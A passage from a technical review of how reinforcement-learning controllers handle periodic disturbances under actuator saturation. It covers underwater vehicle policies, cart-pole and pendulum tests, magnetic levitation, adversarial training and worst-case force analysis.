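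Further experiments changed the simulated vehicle but not the policy. Making the vehicle 10 kilograms lighter or heavier had little effect. Varying the horizontal control limits between 86 and 112 newtons had a moderate effect, which Wang attributes to most commands already being at the limits. A delay of 100 milliseconds did more harm, as the timing errors in the previous section suggest it would. The delay was only 9 degrees of a 4-second wave, but it also distorted the motion record that the estimator relied on. A policy that is usually saturated can therefore tolerate some errors in the size of its thrust but still be sensitive to errors in timing.

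Wang then tested the two-part policy on a model of the vehicle learned from real motion data, together with the recorded open-water forces. The policy controlled the vehicle poorly at first. After further training on that model, it brought the vehicle to within 0.4 metres of its target in a plotted run. Both the vehicle model and the waves had changed, so the initial poor control can't be attributed to the waves alone. In one plotted comparison, the estimator's sum of five sines followed the recorded force closely. This suggests a policy trained on sums of sines can represent at least some real waves, even where its thrust is not good enough.

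*Disturbance-aware reinforcement learning for rejecting excessive disturbances* (Lu and Hu, 2023) continues the work on jointly trained networks. Its DO-net adds a GRU that imitates prediction, so that the network encodes both the current disturbance and how it changes. In simulated position-holding tasks, DO-net outperformed DOB-Net and came closer to an ideal computed by a commercial solver with exact knowledge of the disturbance. DO-net did this without knowing the disturbance in advance, so weak thrusters and a lack of foresight do not fully explain DOB-Net's shortfall. This room for improvement could not have been detected from a record of DOB-Net hitting its actuator limits.

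### What the trained network does with the waves

Scores alone can't show whether what a policy has learned would work in new waves, so it helps to look inside the network. In *A²*, Lu and Liu converted a simplified DOB-Net with one GRU into a finite-state machine, which is a list of internal states, each with an action, and rules for moving between them.

They first trained the network as usual and recorded its inputs and actions. They then trained small compression networks that pass each signal through a few units that can only be −1, 0 or 1. Four units allow 3⁴ = 81 actions. With three units, the penalty in the reward nearly doubled, so they used four. Inserting the compression networks for inputs and actions made the policy 31% worse at first, and further training reduced the drop to about 10%. A third network compressed the GRU's memory in the same way.

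Over 400 episodes, the compressed network passed through 16,931 different memory states. An algorithm merged states with compatible actions and transitions, leaving 114. Only the six states described earlier, five of them at the control limits, occurred in at least 17 of the 20 episodes that Lu and Liu then examined.

Full thrust in either direction along three axes gives eight possible combinations, and the policy regularly used five of them, including two pairs of exact opposites. Lu and Liu found repeating cycles in 14 of the 20 episodes, and these varied with the waves. The policy alternated between two states when the waves on all three axes had similar periods and phases, and cycled through more states when one axis had a different period.

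The policy pushed in step with the waves, but it could have done so without predicting them. A simpler rule could calculate the wave force from the last step's motion and push against it in the next step. Its pushes would be late by about one step of 0.05 seconds, or 4.5 degrees of a 4-second wave, which would be hard to see in a plot. At unfamiliar frequencies, the simpler rule would work for any wave that is slow compared with the time step, whereas a learned rhythm might work only for periods like those in training.

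The selection also favours saturated states. Every wave in the study exceeded the control limits, so any sensible policy would reach full thrust near the crests in nearly every episode. Gentler actions between the crests vary more from wave to wave and are less likely to occur in 17 of 20 episodes. Wang, Lu and Liu found that one of their policies mostly commanded forces around the limits but behaved differently near the target, where Wang's thesis says the forces were spread evenly over the available range. The five saturated states therefore probably leave out some of the fine control that keeps the vehicle on target.

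All of the test waves came from the same ranges as the training waves. The cycles therefore show how the policy handled new draws of amplitude, period and phase, but Lu and Liu did not test whether the cycles persist outside those ranges.

### Ten seconds is a short test

The periods in the *A²* study depend on how one reads its equation for the wave force:

d(t) = A sin(πt/T + φ), with T between 2 and 4 seconds

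A sine repeats when its argument grows by 2π, so the formula as written gives a period of 2T, or 4 to 8 seconds. However, the study calls T the period, and the usual formula for a wave of period T uses 2πt/T. The 2018 paper gives periods of 4 to 8 seconds, which supports the formula as written, while the thesis gives 2 to 4 seconds for its largest sine.

On the literal reading, a 10-second episode contains two and a half cycles of the fastest wave but only one and a quarter of the slowest, which has a period of 8 seconds. Scoring covers the last 2.5 seconds, so for the slowest wave it starts before the first cycle is complete, when the vehicle may still be recovering from its random starting position and speed.

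Missing the peak of a steady swing causes only a limited error. In an 8-second wave, the vehicle is furthest from its target every 4 seconds, on alternating sides. A 2.5-second window misses both sides' peaks for 37.5% of starting phases, but even with the worst timing it captures 83% of the maximum distance. If the true periods are 2 to 4 seconds, the window always contains a maximum.

Slow changes in the motion are harder to detect. Two sines with periods of 4 and 5 seconds crest together only once every 20 seconds, so a 10-second episode of their sum may miss the strongest push. Short episodes also can't show whether small errors build up over many waves. Each wave kept the same parameters throughout an episode, so the policies never had to recover when a heavy swell gave way to a light one.

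A recurrent policy has a further problem because its memory is reset to zero at the start of each 200-step episode, while a vehicle inspecting a bridge for an hour would run for 72,000 steps. Over that time the memory could reach values that never occurred in training. It could also settle into a stable cycle and work well, but 10-second runs are too short to show which would happen.

### Real forces on a simulated vehicle

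The recordings came from real water, but the simulation replayed the same forces wherever the vehicle went. In the sea, the force depends partly on the vehicle's position and speed, as Wang acknowledges. A 2-second wave in deep water is about 6 metres long, so a vehicle half a metre off target along the wave's path meets each crest about 29 degrees of phase early or late.

Both recordings also leave out the forces that would arise as a policy moved the vehicle through the waves. The tank vehicle floated freely, so its accelerations give the force on a drifting vehicle. A vehicle holding its position would have water moving past it faster and could experience stronger drag. The robot on the pole recorded the force on a vehicle that could not move.

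The thesis built its vehicle model from real motion data, but its policies controlled only simulated vehicles. Wang calls deployment on a real robot the ultimate goal and discusses doing this in a wave tank or in open water. A tank would need a generator whose settings produce known waves at the vehicle's position. Open water has natural waves, but the robot would have to estimate its own position from cameras, motion sensors or sonar, despite an unstable platform and blurred images. The policy would then have to handle errors in that estimate as well as the waves.

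## How do policies fare under periodic forces they never trained on?

The underwater policies had at least trained on waves. Other researchers have trained controllers without any periodic force and then tested them under one. Every test waveform was therefore new to the controller, which makes the tests demanding in that respect. But in several of them the actuator was far stronger than the periodic force, so a good result is little evidence of how a saturated controller would perform.

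### Sawtooth and triangle waves on a cart-pole

*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of four kinds of policy trained to balance a pole on a cart. Two were standard PPO and SAC. The other two, RARL and RAP, aim to make the policy more robust by training it against learned opponents that disturb it. Training included no other injected disturbances. The researchers then tested each policy in 25 episodes of up to 250 steps at each disturbance level.

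Two of the test disturbances were periodic. The sawtooth wave rises steadily to its peak and drops back at once, and the triangle wave falls as steadily as it rises. The researchers applied each wave in three places:

- **Actions:** a force on the cart, along its track
- **Dynamics:** a force on the top of the pole
- **Observations:** an error added to the measured positions, angles and speeds

The four policies did best when the wave disturbed their actions. PPO's score dropped least in that case, and SAC was among the weakest. All four did poorly when the wave pushed the pole, although RARL was slightly ahead at small amplitudes. When the wave corrupted the observations, all four scores soon fell to zero. RARL and RAP, the two policies trained for robustness, failed more often than PPO and SAC under the sawtooth wave, so that training brought no clear benefit.

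Physics partly explains the ranking of the three places where disturbances act. A force on the cart acts where the actuator does, so an equal and opposite command cancels it. The policy can counter a push on the pole only indirectly, by moving the cart under it. One newton also loads a 0.1-kilogram pole much more heavily than a 1-kilogram cart, and an error in a sensor reading has no equivalent in newtons. The results therefore don't show that policies are naturally good at resisting forces on their actuators.

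The triangle wave reduced performance slightly more than the sawtooth. This may be because its fundamental is 27% larger at the same peak, while the sawtooth has more of its strength in fast harmonics that a heavy cart smooths out. Glossop and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The tests varied the amplitude of the waves, but their frequency was not reported and saturation was not recorded. The results therefore don't show whether a slower or faster wave would have been worse, or whether the policies failed because the actuators reached their limits. All test episodes also began from the same state. A sawtooth wave isn't random, so unless something else varied, 25 episodes may be little more than one run repeated. A different starting state could have led to a different steady response, as in the examples of jump resonance.

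The same paper includes tests on a simulated drone, with random noise added to the thrust commanded from each motor. If a simulator adds such a disturbance before it clips commands to the motors' limits, rather than after, a saturated policy would look immune to it. A motor commanded to 150% of its limit delivers 100%, and it still delivers 100% if the disturbance changes the command to 130% or 170%.

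### Does noise in training help?

Glossop and colleagues also retrained PPO and RAP with white noise, which changes at random from one step to the next, and tested them with various levels of the same noise. Policies trained without noise almost always did best, even in noisy tests, although training with noise gave a small gain under strong noise on the pole. Training PPO for twice as long did not help, and adding noise to the observations during training reduced the score to almost zero.

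The researchers suggest that the network failed to learn the cart-pole and the noise at the same time. White noise also prepares a policy poorly for waves, because its past values contain no information about the next push, so there is no timing to learn. But they did not test the noise-trained policies on the sawtooth or triangle waves, so the experiment doesn't settle whether training on noise helps with those.

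Varying the plant during training worked better on the cart-pole. The researchers trained PPO with random pole lengths, pole masses and cart masses, then tapped the pole with random forces that had not occurred in training. The average error fell from 20.6 for ordinary PPO to 1.5 for the version trained with the widest variation. But on the drone, the same technique failed to reach a low error even in training. The taps were also irregular, so the cart-pole result is a reason to try this method against periodic forces, not evidence that it works against them.

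### Waves much weaker than the actuator

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) reports both the force of the waves and the control limits, so the demand ratio is easy to calculate. The policies choose a command and how long to hold it, up to 0.4 seconds on the pendulum, because fewer updates reduce computation and communication. A conventional backup controller takes over for one short step whenever a prediction shows the plant leaning too far or leaving its allowed area. The researchers trained the policies without outside forces, then ran 100 simulated episodes for each test condition.

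| Plant | Periodic force | Demand ratio | Average time between updates | Steps taken over by backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | None | 0 | 0.389 s | 0.04% |
| Pendulum | 0.3 N·m, 1 cycle/s | 0.15 | 0.333 s | 5% |
| Pendulum | 0.5 N·m, 2 cycles/s | 0.25 | 0.108 s | 77% |
| Cart-pole | None | 0 | 0.319 s | 0.02% |
| Cart-pole | 1.5 N, 1 cycle/s | 0.075 | 0.270 s | 2% |
| Cart-pole | 2.5 N, 2 cycles/s | 0.125 | 0.250 s | 5% |
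| Planar drone | None | 0 | 0.290 s | 1% |
| Planar drone | 0.8 N, 1 cycle/s | 0.16 | 0.290 s | 1% |
| Planar drone | 1.5 N, 2 cycles/s | 0.30 | 0.289 s | 1% |

Every episode ended safely, but on the pendulum this was due in large part to the backup. Under the stronger wave, the backup took over on 77% of steps. Its steps last only 0.05 seconds, so it was in control about 36% of the time, going by the average in the table. Haroon and colleagues did not repeat the wave test without the backup, so we don't know whether the policy alone would have kept the pendulum up.

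The pendulum policy holds its command constant between updates, which probably contributed to the trouble. At its usual interval of 0.389 seconds, it updates only 1.3 times during each cycle of the faster wave. Between updates, the plant receives the same force whatever the sensors measure. Saturation causes the same loss of feedback, but here the actuator may be far from its limit.

The wave's strength probably mattered more than its frequency. The test doesn't separate the two, because the 2-cycle wave was both stronger and faster. But a constant torque of 0.5 newton-metres made the backup take over even more often, on 89% of steps.

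The drone results are weak evidence, although they look excellent. The waves pushed the drone up and down, while the policy's timing and the backup depend mainly on the drone's tilt. Even without any correction, the 1-kilogram drone's inertia would have limited its swing to 2 centimetres each way under the weaker wave and 1 centimetre under the stronger but faster one. Haroon and colleagues found the same insensitivity in a more detailed drone model, for the same reason.

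The policies in the table may also have had an advantage from training with varied mass. Their undisturbed scores in the disturbance test match those of a second set of policies, which trained with the mass varied between 0.6 and 1.4 times its normal value. If the second set was the one tested, the results don't describe policies trained on a fixed plant.

Success at a demand ratio of 0.25 doesn't imply success at 1.4. At 0.25, cancelling the wave takes at most a quarter of the actuator's strength, leaving at least three quarters to correct badly timed pushes. At 1.4, the wave's peak exceeds the actuator's full strength, so nothing is left for corrections there. The backup controller also needs this spare strength. On the pendulum, Haroon and colleagues made it take over at a predicted lean of 8.6 degrees because its response to the lean alone would reach the control limit at 10.5 degrees.

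The pendulum's difficulties are more informative than the successes. If a policy often needs rescue from a periodic force a quarter as strong as its actuator, there is little reason to expect it to handle a force stronger than the actuator.

### A learned correction with no memory

Da Silva Lima and Bessa (2026), in *Learning-Based Control of a Single-DOF AERO System*, simulated a laboratory rig in which two rotors tilt a body about one axis. A conventional formula calculates the motor voltage from an approximate model of the rig, and a network trained by reinforcement learning adds a correction for what the model gets wrong. During training the rig followed a target angle that moved in a sine wave, with no outside force. The researchers then ran 100 simulations with the force

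d(t) = A[sin ωt + cos ωt + 0.2 sin ωt cos ωt]

One study tested a controller on periodic forces whose amplitude A and frequency ω were drawn at random for each run, without retraining the network. It reports that the rig stayed close to its target and concludes that the controller generalizes well.

The first two terms of the force add up to a single sine with an amplitude of 1.41A, and the last is a small second harmonic with an amplitude of 0.1A. The test therefore mostly covers new frequencies and strengths, with little variety in waveform. The combined peak is 1.51A, so using A as the peak force would make the demand ratio a third too low.

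How hard the test was depends on the ranges of A and ω, which the paper does not give. The conventional formula can handle fast waves by itself. With an accurate model and the study's settings, it reduces a disturbance that would accelerate the rig by D to an angle error of

D/(ω² + 9)

For a disturbance of 1 radian per second squared, the error is 6 degrees at 0.1 cycles per second but 1.2 degrees at 1 cycle per second. If most of the randomly drawn disturbances were fast, good results were likely whatever the network had learned.

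Averaging could have hidden large errors too. The paper presents the response averaged over the 100 runs, each with its own frequency. If the errors were averaged with their signs, positive errors in some runs would cancel negative ones in others. The average of a hundred sine waves with equal amplitude and unrelated timing has only about a tenth of their individual amplitude.

A more basic reason to doubt that the network had learned to recognise waves is that it receives the current angle and speed and those of the target, with no record of past motion or voltages. Like the underwater policies without a history, it can respond to displacement that the wave has already caused but can't infer the force itself. Da Silva Lima and Bessa take the correction's oscillation under the wave as a sign that it captured the wave's structure, but the correction also oscillated in the undisturbed runs,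 because the target was moving.

The test can't measure the effects of saturation, because the equations of motion have no voltage limit. With the study's parameters, the simulated motor needs about 33 volts just to keep the rig on course at the ends of its swing. Cancelling an extra 1 radian per second squared of acceleration takes another 14 volts. The simulation supplies the required voltage however strong the waves are, but a real motor would reach its limit as they grew stronger.

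### A frequency sweep on real hardware

*End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System* (Hartmann, Stranghöner and Neumann, 2025) tested a wide range of frequencies on a physical machine. Electromagnetic coils hold a flat carrier in the air, and a recurrent network sets the coils' currents 4,000 times a second. The network learned by copying the recorded actions of the manufacturer's controller, not by reinforcement learning. The recordings covered 11,000 lift-offs of 1.5 seconds each, with sudden jumps in the target position so that the network could learn to recover.

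The researchers applied a sine wave of 0.5 mm or 0.5 degrees to one axis at a time, sweeping its frequency from 0.1 to 25.6 Hz. The carrier stayed in the air throughout. Up to 5 Hz, the network with an added correction for steady position errors lagged less vertically than the manufacturer's controller. The manufacturer's controller did better overall, especially in rotation about the vertical axis, where it amplified the motion less.

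The sine seems to have moved the target rather than pushed the carrier. A moving target can load the actuator as an outside force does. Following this one takes almost no force at 0.1 cycles per second, but following it fully at 25.6 cycles per second would take 1.3 times the carrier's weight. However, the controller receives the target position as an input, while it would have to infer an outside force from its effects. The sweep therefore didn't test that inference, which is the hardest part of dealing with a wave.

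It is also unclear whether the coils reached their maximum force. To protect the hardware, Hartmann and colleagues clipped the currents to a fixed range during recording, training and use, although the manufacturer's controller sometimes exceeded it. They don't report how often the network reached the limits of that range. A carrier that lags behind a fast-moving target needs less force than one that follows it exactly, so the coils may have had plenty of force to spare even at 25.6 cycles per second.

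The experiment is more useful as evidence about memory. The network trained on sequences of 50 steps, or 12.5 milliseconds, while one cycle of the slowest sine lasts 40,000 steps. It stayed stable, which mildly eases the worry that a recurrent policy's memory may drift in long runs. But this depended on how strongly training penalized large network weights, and only one of three penalty strengths produced a controller that reliably followed unfamiliar targets.

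### A new control limit instead of a new wave

In *Generalist AI Control*, Agyei and Sarhadi (2026) trained one network to imitate 25 conventional controllers, each designed for a different plant. These were LQI controllers, which combine feedback on the plant's state with an integrator. A label tells the network which plant it is controlling. They then changed the actuator by imposing control limits that had not been part of training on a plant made of two masses joined by a spring.

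Without a limit on the command, the LQI controller's command peaked at 1.36 and the network's at 1.34 for a standard step in the target. With a limit of 0.5, the LQI controller oscillated before settling, while the network reached the target with little overshoot. With a limit of 0.25, the LQI controller lost control of the plant and the network remained stable. On a simulated chemical reactor with a limit on how fast the command could change, the LQI controller again produced large oscillations and the network did not.

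The comparison is less impressive if the LQI controller had no protection against windup. Agyei and Sarhadi blame windup for its failure on the reactor, and they mention no such protection in their account of the tests. In Sarhadi's underwater-vehicle simulations, the system was stable only with such protection. A fair test would repeat both experiments with standard anti-windup protection on the LQI controller.

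The network probably succeeds because it calculates each command from only the last eight measurements of the plant's state and target. An error from a long period of saturation therefore drops out of its input after eight steps instead of building up as it would in an integrator.

This advantage doesn't make the network suitable for waves. Its input contains no past commands, so it would have trouble separating the effect of a wave from the effect of its own pushes. A step change in the target also takes a burst of force at the start, after which the actuator can often come off its limit, whereas a wave too strong for the actuator to counter would drive it back to its limit in every cycle.

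### Two learned controllers on one machine

In *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems*, Truong, Nguyen and Doan (2026) run two learned policies on the same machine. One tilts a board to steer a marble through a maze, and the other balances a pendulum mounted on that board. The board's tilting disturbs the pendulum, and the pendulum's motor shakes the board and the marble.

The pendulum policy trained in simulation on random tilts of up to 15 degrees, the range expected on the real machine, with no further training on the hardware. The researchers report a high success rate over a wide range of board movements. Adding a second axis of tilt reduced performance more than faster tilting did. The test disturbances were mostly new samples from the training range, though the real hardware was also new to the policy. A sensor gives the policy the board's angle and speed of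 tilt, so unlike DOB-Net, it doesn't have to infer the disturbance from past motion.

The maze policy had not trained with the pendulum's shaking. Its success rate fell sharply when the pendulum started, then returned to its earlier level after a few more training episodes. It recovered because it kept learning on the machine. A policy whose network is fixed before use would have stayed at the lower level. The marble goes back to the start after a failure, but a drone or an underwater vehicle may not get a second attempt.

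### The tests side by side

The second-to-last column shows that these studies recorded little about saturation. The saturation share is known only for the aero rig, because its simulated motor has no limit to reach.

| Study and plant | Disturbance in training | Test | Meaning of "unseen" | Demand ratio | Saturation share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glossop and colleagues: cart-pole | None, apart from RARL's and RAP's opponents | Sawtooth and triangle waves | New waveform | Not given | Not given | Best with waves on actions; poor with waves on the pole or sensors |
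| Haroon and colleagues: pendulum | None, but possibly varied mass | 1 and 2 cycles/s | New waveform | 0.15 and 0.25 | Not given | Safe, with backup on 5% and 77% of steps |
| Haroon and colleagues: cart-pole | As above | 1 and 2 cycles/s | New waveform | 0.075 and 0.125 | Not given | Safe, with backup on 2% and 5% of steps |
| Haroon and colleagues: planar drone | As above | 1 and 2 cycles/s | New waveform | 0.16 and 0.30 | Not given | Almost unaffected |
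| Da Silva Lima and Bessa: aero rig | Moving target, no outside force | Near-sine, random strength and frequency | New waveform | No limit in model | 0% | Small average error |
| Hartmann and colleagues: magnetic levitation | Jumps in target | Sine, apparently in target, 0.1–25.6 cycles/s | New waveform | Not given | Not given | Stable |
| Agyei and Sarhadi: two masses and a spring | None | Lower control limits, no wave | Value outside the range | No wave | Not given | Network stable; LQI oscillated, then diverged |
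| Truong and colleagues: pendulum on a moving board | Random tilts | Tilts commanded by the maze policy | Mostly new draws | Not given | Not given | High success rate |

No test in the table combines an unfamiliar wave with a demand ratio known to be above 1. One network coped with a tighter limit and other controllers coped with new waves, but these were different controllers on different plants. Even if a single controller had done both separately, that would not show that it could do both at once. A policy can handle a low limit when the load is brief, and a new wave when it has force left to correct its timing, yet fail when the wave takes up that force in every cycle.

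## What does adversarial forcing reveal that a sine wave does not?

In the tests described so far, researchers mostly chose the type of force in advance. An adversarial test instead searches for the force that does the most damage within stated limits. For a simple linear loop, an engineer can work out this worst force by hand. The result shows what a sine test misses and provides a benchmark for the computer searches that more complicated loops need.

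### The worst force on a linear loop

Suppose a controller and its plant form a stable linear loop, with the actuator well inside its limits. The loop's impulse response, g(τ), is the displacement that remains τ seconds after a brief kick of unit size. The displacement at time t adds up what remains of every earlier push:

x(t) = ∫ g(τ) d(t − τ) dτ

If the disturbance can't exceed D in either direction, it does the most damage by pushing with +D wherever g(τ) is positive and −D wherever g(τ) is negative. Every push then adds to the displacement, and the total is

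largest displacement = D ∫ |g(τ)| dτ

The worst disturbance switches between its extremes. *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019) defines the peak-to-peak norm as the largest possible ratio of peak output to peak input. *Minimizing transients via the Kreiss system norm* (2023) uses this norm for disturbances that never die away.

For a plant on a spring, g is a fading oscillation that changes sign every half-cycle, so the worst force is close to a square wave at resonance. With a damping ratio ζ of 0.05, each half-cycle of g is q = e^(−πζ/√(1−ζ²)) = 0.854 times the size of the one before. A static deflection is D/k, the distance that a constant force equal to the disturbance's peak would hold the spring from rest. The most recent half-cycle of the force contributes 1 + q static deflections, and each earlier half-cycle contributes q times as much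 as the one after it. The sum is (1 + q)/(1 − q), or 12.7 static deflections, compared with 10.0 for a sine wave with the same peak, also at resonance.

The worst-case swing is therefore only 27% larger than the swing produced by a well-chosen sine wave. Both swings build up slowly, reaching 79% of their final size after five cycles, so a short test understates both. If the loop has several natural frequencies, g changes sign at irregular intervals, and the worst force may not have a single frequency.

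### Why saturation widens the gap

The formula assumes that g does not change with the size of the motion. When the command exceeds the control limit, the controller's effective gain falls, so a loop that depends on its controller for damping loses some damping as the swing grows.

Suppose the plant's own damping ratio is 0.01, and the controller raises it to 0.05 by pushing against the motion in proportion to its speed. The energy balance used earlier for resonance gives the following swings, in units of the static deflection D/k.

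| Demand ratio | Sine at resonance | Square wave at resonance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 12.7 |
| 1.2 | 10.0 | 15.2 |
| 1.6 | 12.8 | 24.5 |
| 2.0 | 18.8 | 32.0 |

At a ratio of 1.2, the sine wave never saturates the controller, so the test matches the linear prediction exactly and reveals no problem. The square wave does saturate it, and the swing is a fifth larger than the supposed worst case of 12.7. At a ratio of 2, the swing is two and a half times that worst case.

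*Computational Analysis of Control Systems Using Dynamic Optimization* (2009) defines the worst-case gain as a function of the disturbance's size and measures it along a particular trajectory. The gain is constant for a linear loop, but in the example it rises from 12.7 for weak disturbances to at least 32 at a demand ratio of 2. The gain measured in gentle waves therefore can't be used to predict the response to strong ones.

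On an unstable plant, the linear formula can fail to predict a complete loss of control. In the earlier model dx/dt = ax + u + d, with a = 1, a control limit of 2 and a commanded control of u = −3x, the formula gives a largest error of 0.75 for a disturbance with a peak of 1.5. A sine wave with that peak and a 9-second period saturates the actuator briefly, but x stays within about 0.8. A square wave with the same peak and period pushes in one direction for 4.5 seconds at a time, and x diverges during the first half-cycle. The demand ratio is 0.75 in both cases, so the actuator is stronger than the disturbance throughout.

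### Training against an opponent

A neural policy rarely has a simple impulse response to integrate, so researchers train a second network, the adversary, to find damaging forces. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) set this up as a two-player game in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL). At every time step, both networks receive the plant's state, the policy chooses its action, and the adversary chooses a force at points the designer has selected. The adversary loses whatever reward the policy earns.

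Ideally, training would find the policy whose worst-case reward is highest. Solving the game exactly would take too much computation, so Pinto and colleagues alternate between two phases:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and improve the policy for a set number of iterations.
2. Hold the policy fixed and improve the adversary.

On the cart-pole, the adversary used more than one attack. When the cart was at rest and the pole was leaning, it pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to stay under the pole and risked running out of track. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the policy could have steadied the pole by slowing the cart. A sine wave with a fixed phase would produce these combinations only by chance.

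Pinto and colleagues also used an adversary purely as a test, by freezing a finished policy and training a new adversary against it. RARL policies did better than ordinary ones, but the test somewhat favours them because they had trained against adversaries of the same kind.

Training against a single adversary can prepare a policy well for one kind of push and badly for others. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east while an adversary applies wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north in a given state, the robot learns to push north there. It may keep pushing north when the wind stops, and fall over.

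Their method, RAP, trains several adversaries from different random starting points and picks one at random for each episode. To check for overfitting, they swapped adversaries between policies from separate training runs. Policies trained against one adversary scored well against their own and very badly against the others, while policies trained against three did well whichever adversaries they faced.

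The benefit was less clear when Vinitsky and colleagues tested the policies without an adversary on simulated robots with altered friction. A one-legged hopper scored an average of 472 after training with ordinary PPO, 913 with one adversary and 1,598 with three. A four-legged "ant" scored 3,206 with one adversary and 3,203 with five. None of these tests used a periodic force. Glossop and colleagues did use one in their cart-pole tests, and neither RARL nor RAP clearly beat PPO.

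### How strong should the opponent be?

Whether a policy can learn about saturation from adversarial training depends on the adversary's force budget. Vinitsky and colleagues let the policy's actions range from −1 to 1 and limited the adversary's to ±0.25. Both act on the plant in the same place, so the demand ratio is at most 0.25. Such training may still be useful, but the adversary never overpowers the actuator.

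They also clip the two actions separately before adding them. As noted earlier, clipping the sum instead would make a saturated policy seem immune to the adversary, so training could reward saturation merely because of how the software clips the actions.

An adversary with a force budget above the control limit can make the task impossible. The 1-kilogram platform has 2-newton thrusters, and an adversary with 2.2 newtons could push it steadily in one direction. Even at full opposing thrust, the platform would accelerate at 0.2 metres per second squared and be 10 metres away after 10 seconds. The 2.8-newton sine wave used earlier is much less harmful because it reverses. An adversary with such a large budget therefore needs another restriction, such as a force that averages zero over each cycle.

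On the unstable plant with an actuator limit of 2, a controller can guarantee recovery against an adversary of strength D only while x is between −(2 − D) and 2 − D. This region runs from −1.5 to 1.5 when D is 0.5, shrinks to between −0.2 and 0.2 when D is 1.8, and disappears when D is 2. When D is close to 2, most training episodes would fail whatever the policy did, so the policy would learn little from the reward.

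Experience with training is consistent with this. Pinto and colleagues warn that very strong adversaries make learning unstable. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) reports that, in the team's experience, four existing methods failed to learn reasonable policies for flying a simulated quadrotor under severe random disturbances.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) includes a method that draws a different force budget for each batch of experience and adjusts the distribution of budgets during training. Both networks receive the current budget as an input. A vehicle at sea would have to infer it from the waves.

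Another approach is to penalize the adversary for using force. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trains it to raise the ratio of the policy's total cost to the total squared disturbance. Pushing harder therefore raises the ratio only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the square of the force. In a linear loop that starts at rest on its target, with a squared-error cost, doubling the force quadruples both quantities and the ratio doesn't change. Once the controller saturates, the cost can grow faster than that, so the adversary may be able to raise the ratio by pushing hard enough to cause saturation.

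On a simulated double pendulum, Lee and Lee's method had the lowest cost of the methods compared at every force level, including one beyond the training range. The advantage was smaller on a single pendulum, which is an easier task. Lee and Lee take the ratio from robust control theory but say it gives no formal guarantee, because it measures one policy against one adversary, not every possible disturbance.

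### Searching for a damaging wave

An engineer who only wants to test a finished policy can start with an optimiser, which is simpler than a second network. The optimiser varies the amplitude, frequency and phase of a sine wave, runs the simulation, and moves towards values that increase the error. If the plant has a narrow resonance, a coarse, fixed list of frequencies could easily miss the peak, whereas an optimiser may follow the rising error towards it. With a damping ratio of 0.02, for example, a sine at resonance is amplified 25 times, but one 10% below the resonant frequency is amplified only about 5 times.

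If the optimiser maximises error on the free platform, it will probably settle on the strongest and slowest wave allowed, which no controller could handle. Maximising the gap in error between the policy and a full-knowledge baseline is more likely to find waves that the actuator could have handled but the policy did not.

Falsification tools do a similar job for written requirements. The engineer states a rule, such as "the vehicle stays within 0.2 metres of its target", and the tool looks for a run that breaks it. A typical score is the remaining margin, here 0.2 minus the largest distance in the run, and a negative score means the run breaks the rule. This score depends on the worst moment of the run, whereas an average reward can stay high despite one large excursion.

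*Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) splits the search for the smallest system change that causes a failure into two layers. The upper layer varies the system's properties, and the lower layer searches for a starting state or input that leads to a violation. The method needs no access to the controller's internals, and the study found it more effective than ordinary falsification at locating these smallest changes. For waves, the upper layer could vary amplitude and frequency while the lower layer varied phase and starting state. The starting state is worth including because a saturated loop can respond harmlessly or harmfully to the same wave, depending on where it starts.

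When the equations of motion are known, a computer can also calculate the worst disturbance from every state. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) did this for a simulated quadrotor with two thrust-limited rotors, which had to reach a target without hitting the ground or tilting too far. A network learned which starting states were safe under the worst wind. In simulations from 2,048 random starting states, the outcome matched over 90% of the safe predictions and over 90% of the unsafe ones. The method can help find weak spots, but the quadrotor may still fail from some states marked as safe.

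### A learned attacker on a walking robot

The clearest comparison between adversarial and ordinary testing comes from work on a four-legged robot. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained attackers against two walking policies. The simpler policy had no camera or terrain data and had to walk forwards over flat ground in simulation. The attacker could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis.

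For comparison, they used four standard tests within the same force range:

- a constant push of random size and direction
- random pushes at 0.5 cycles per second
- pushes of maximum size in random directions, also at 0.5 cycles per second
- a single random impact lasting 0.2 seconds

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the standard tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the learned attacker made the robot fall every time. Since one of the standard tests used maximum force, the difference must have come from timing and direction. They didn't test a sine wave, so we don't know how often a well-tuned one would have made the robot fall.

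People also found the weakness hard to exploit. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the robot, using joysticks that controlled the pushes and the robot's sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded, in average times of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. An attacker that was limited to five updates a second and, like the volunteers, had no joint measurements took 1.38 seconds.

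The second policy had been used in a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in underground environments, and was much harder to topple. Shi and colleagues attacked it in three ways: with 15-newton forces on the feet, errors of up to 3 degrees in the measured orientation, and misleading speed commands. No single kind of attack made it fall, but every pair did. They then combined orientation errors with misleading commands on the real robot. As in simulation, it lost its balance with errors of up to 3 degrees and stayed up when they were limited to 2. They did not test the force attacks on the real robot.

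### Would real waves behave like this?

An adversarial attacker might cause failures that would never occur in practice, because it chooses each push based on the vehicle's state, and the sea's pushes aren't chosen this way. Shi and colleagues had a similar problem, since their unrestricted attackers switched between extremes in a way that real sensor errors do not.

However, a force can do damage without observing the state. The worst force on a linear loop is a fixed schedule that can be computed in advance. In a simulation without randomness, an engineer can also record any attack and replay it as a fixed schedule. Replaying it from other starting states, or with slightly different timing, shows how much the attack depended on information about the state. If the robot still falls most of the time, a force that ignores the state is enough to make it fall. If it falls only in the original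 run, the failure is less likely to matter outside the simulator.

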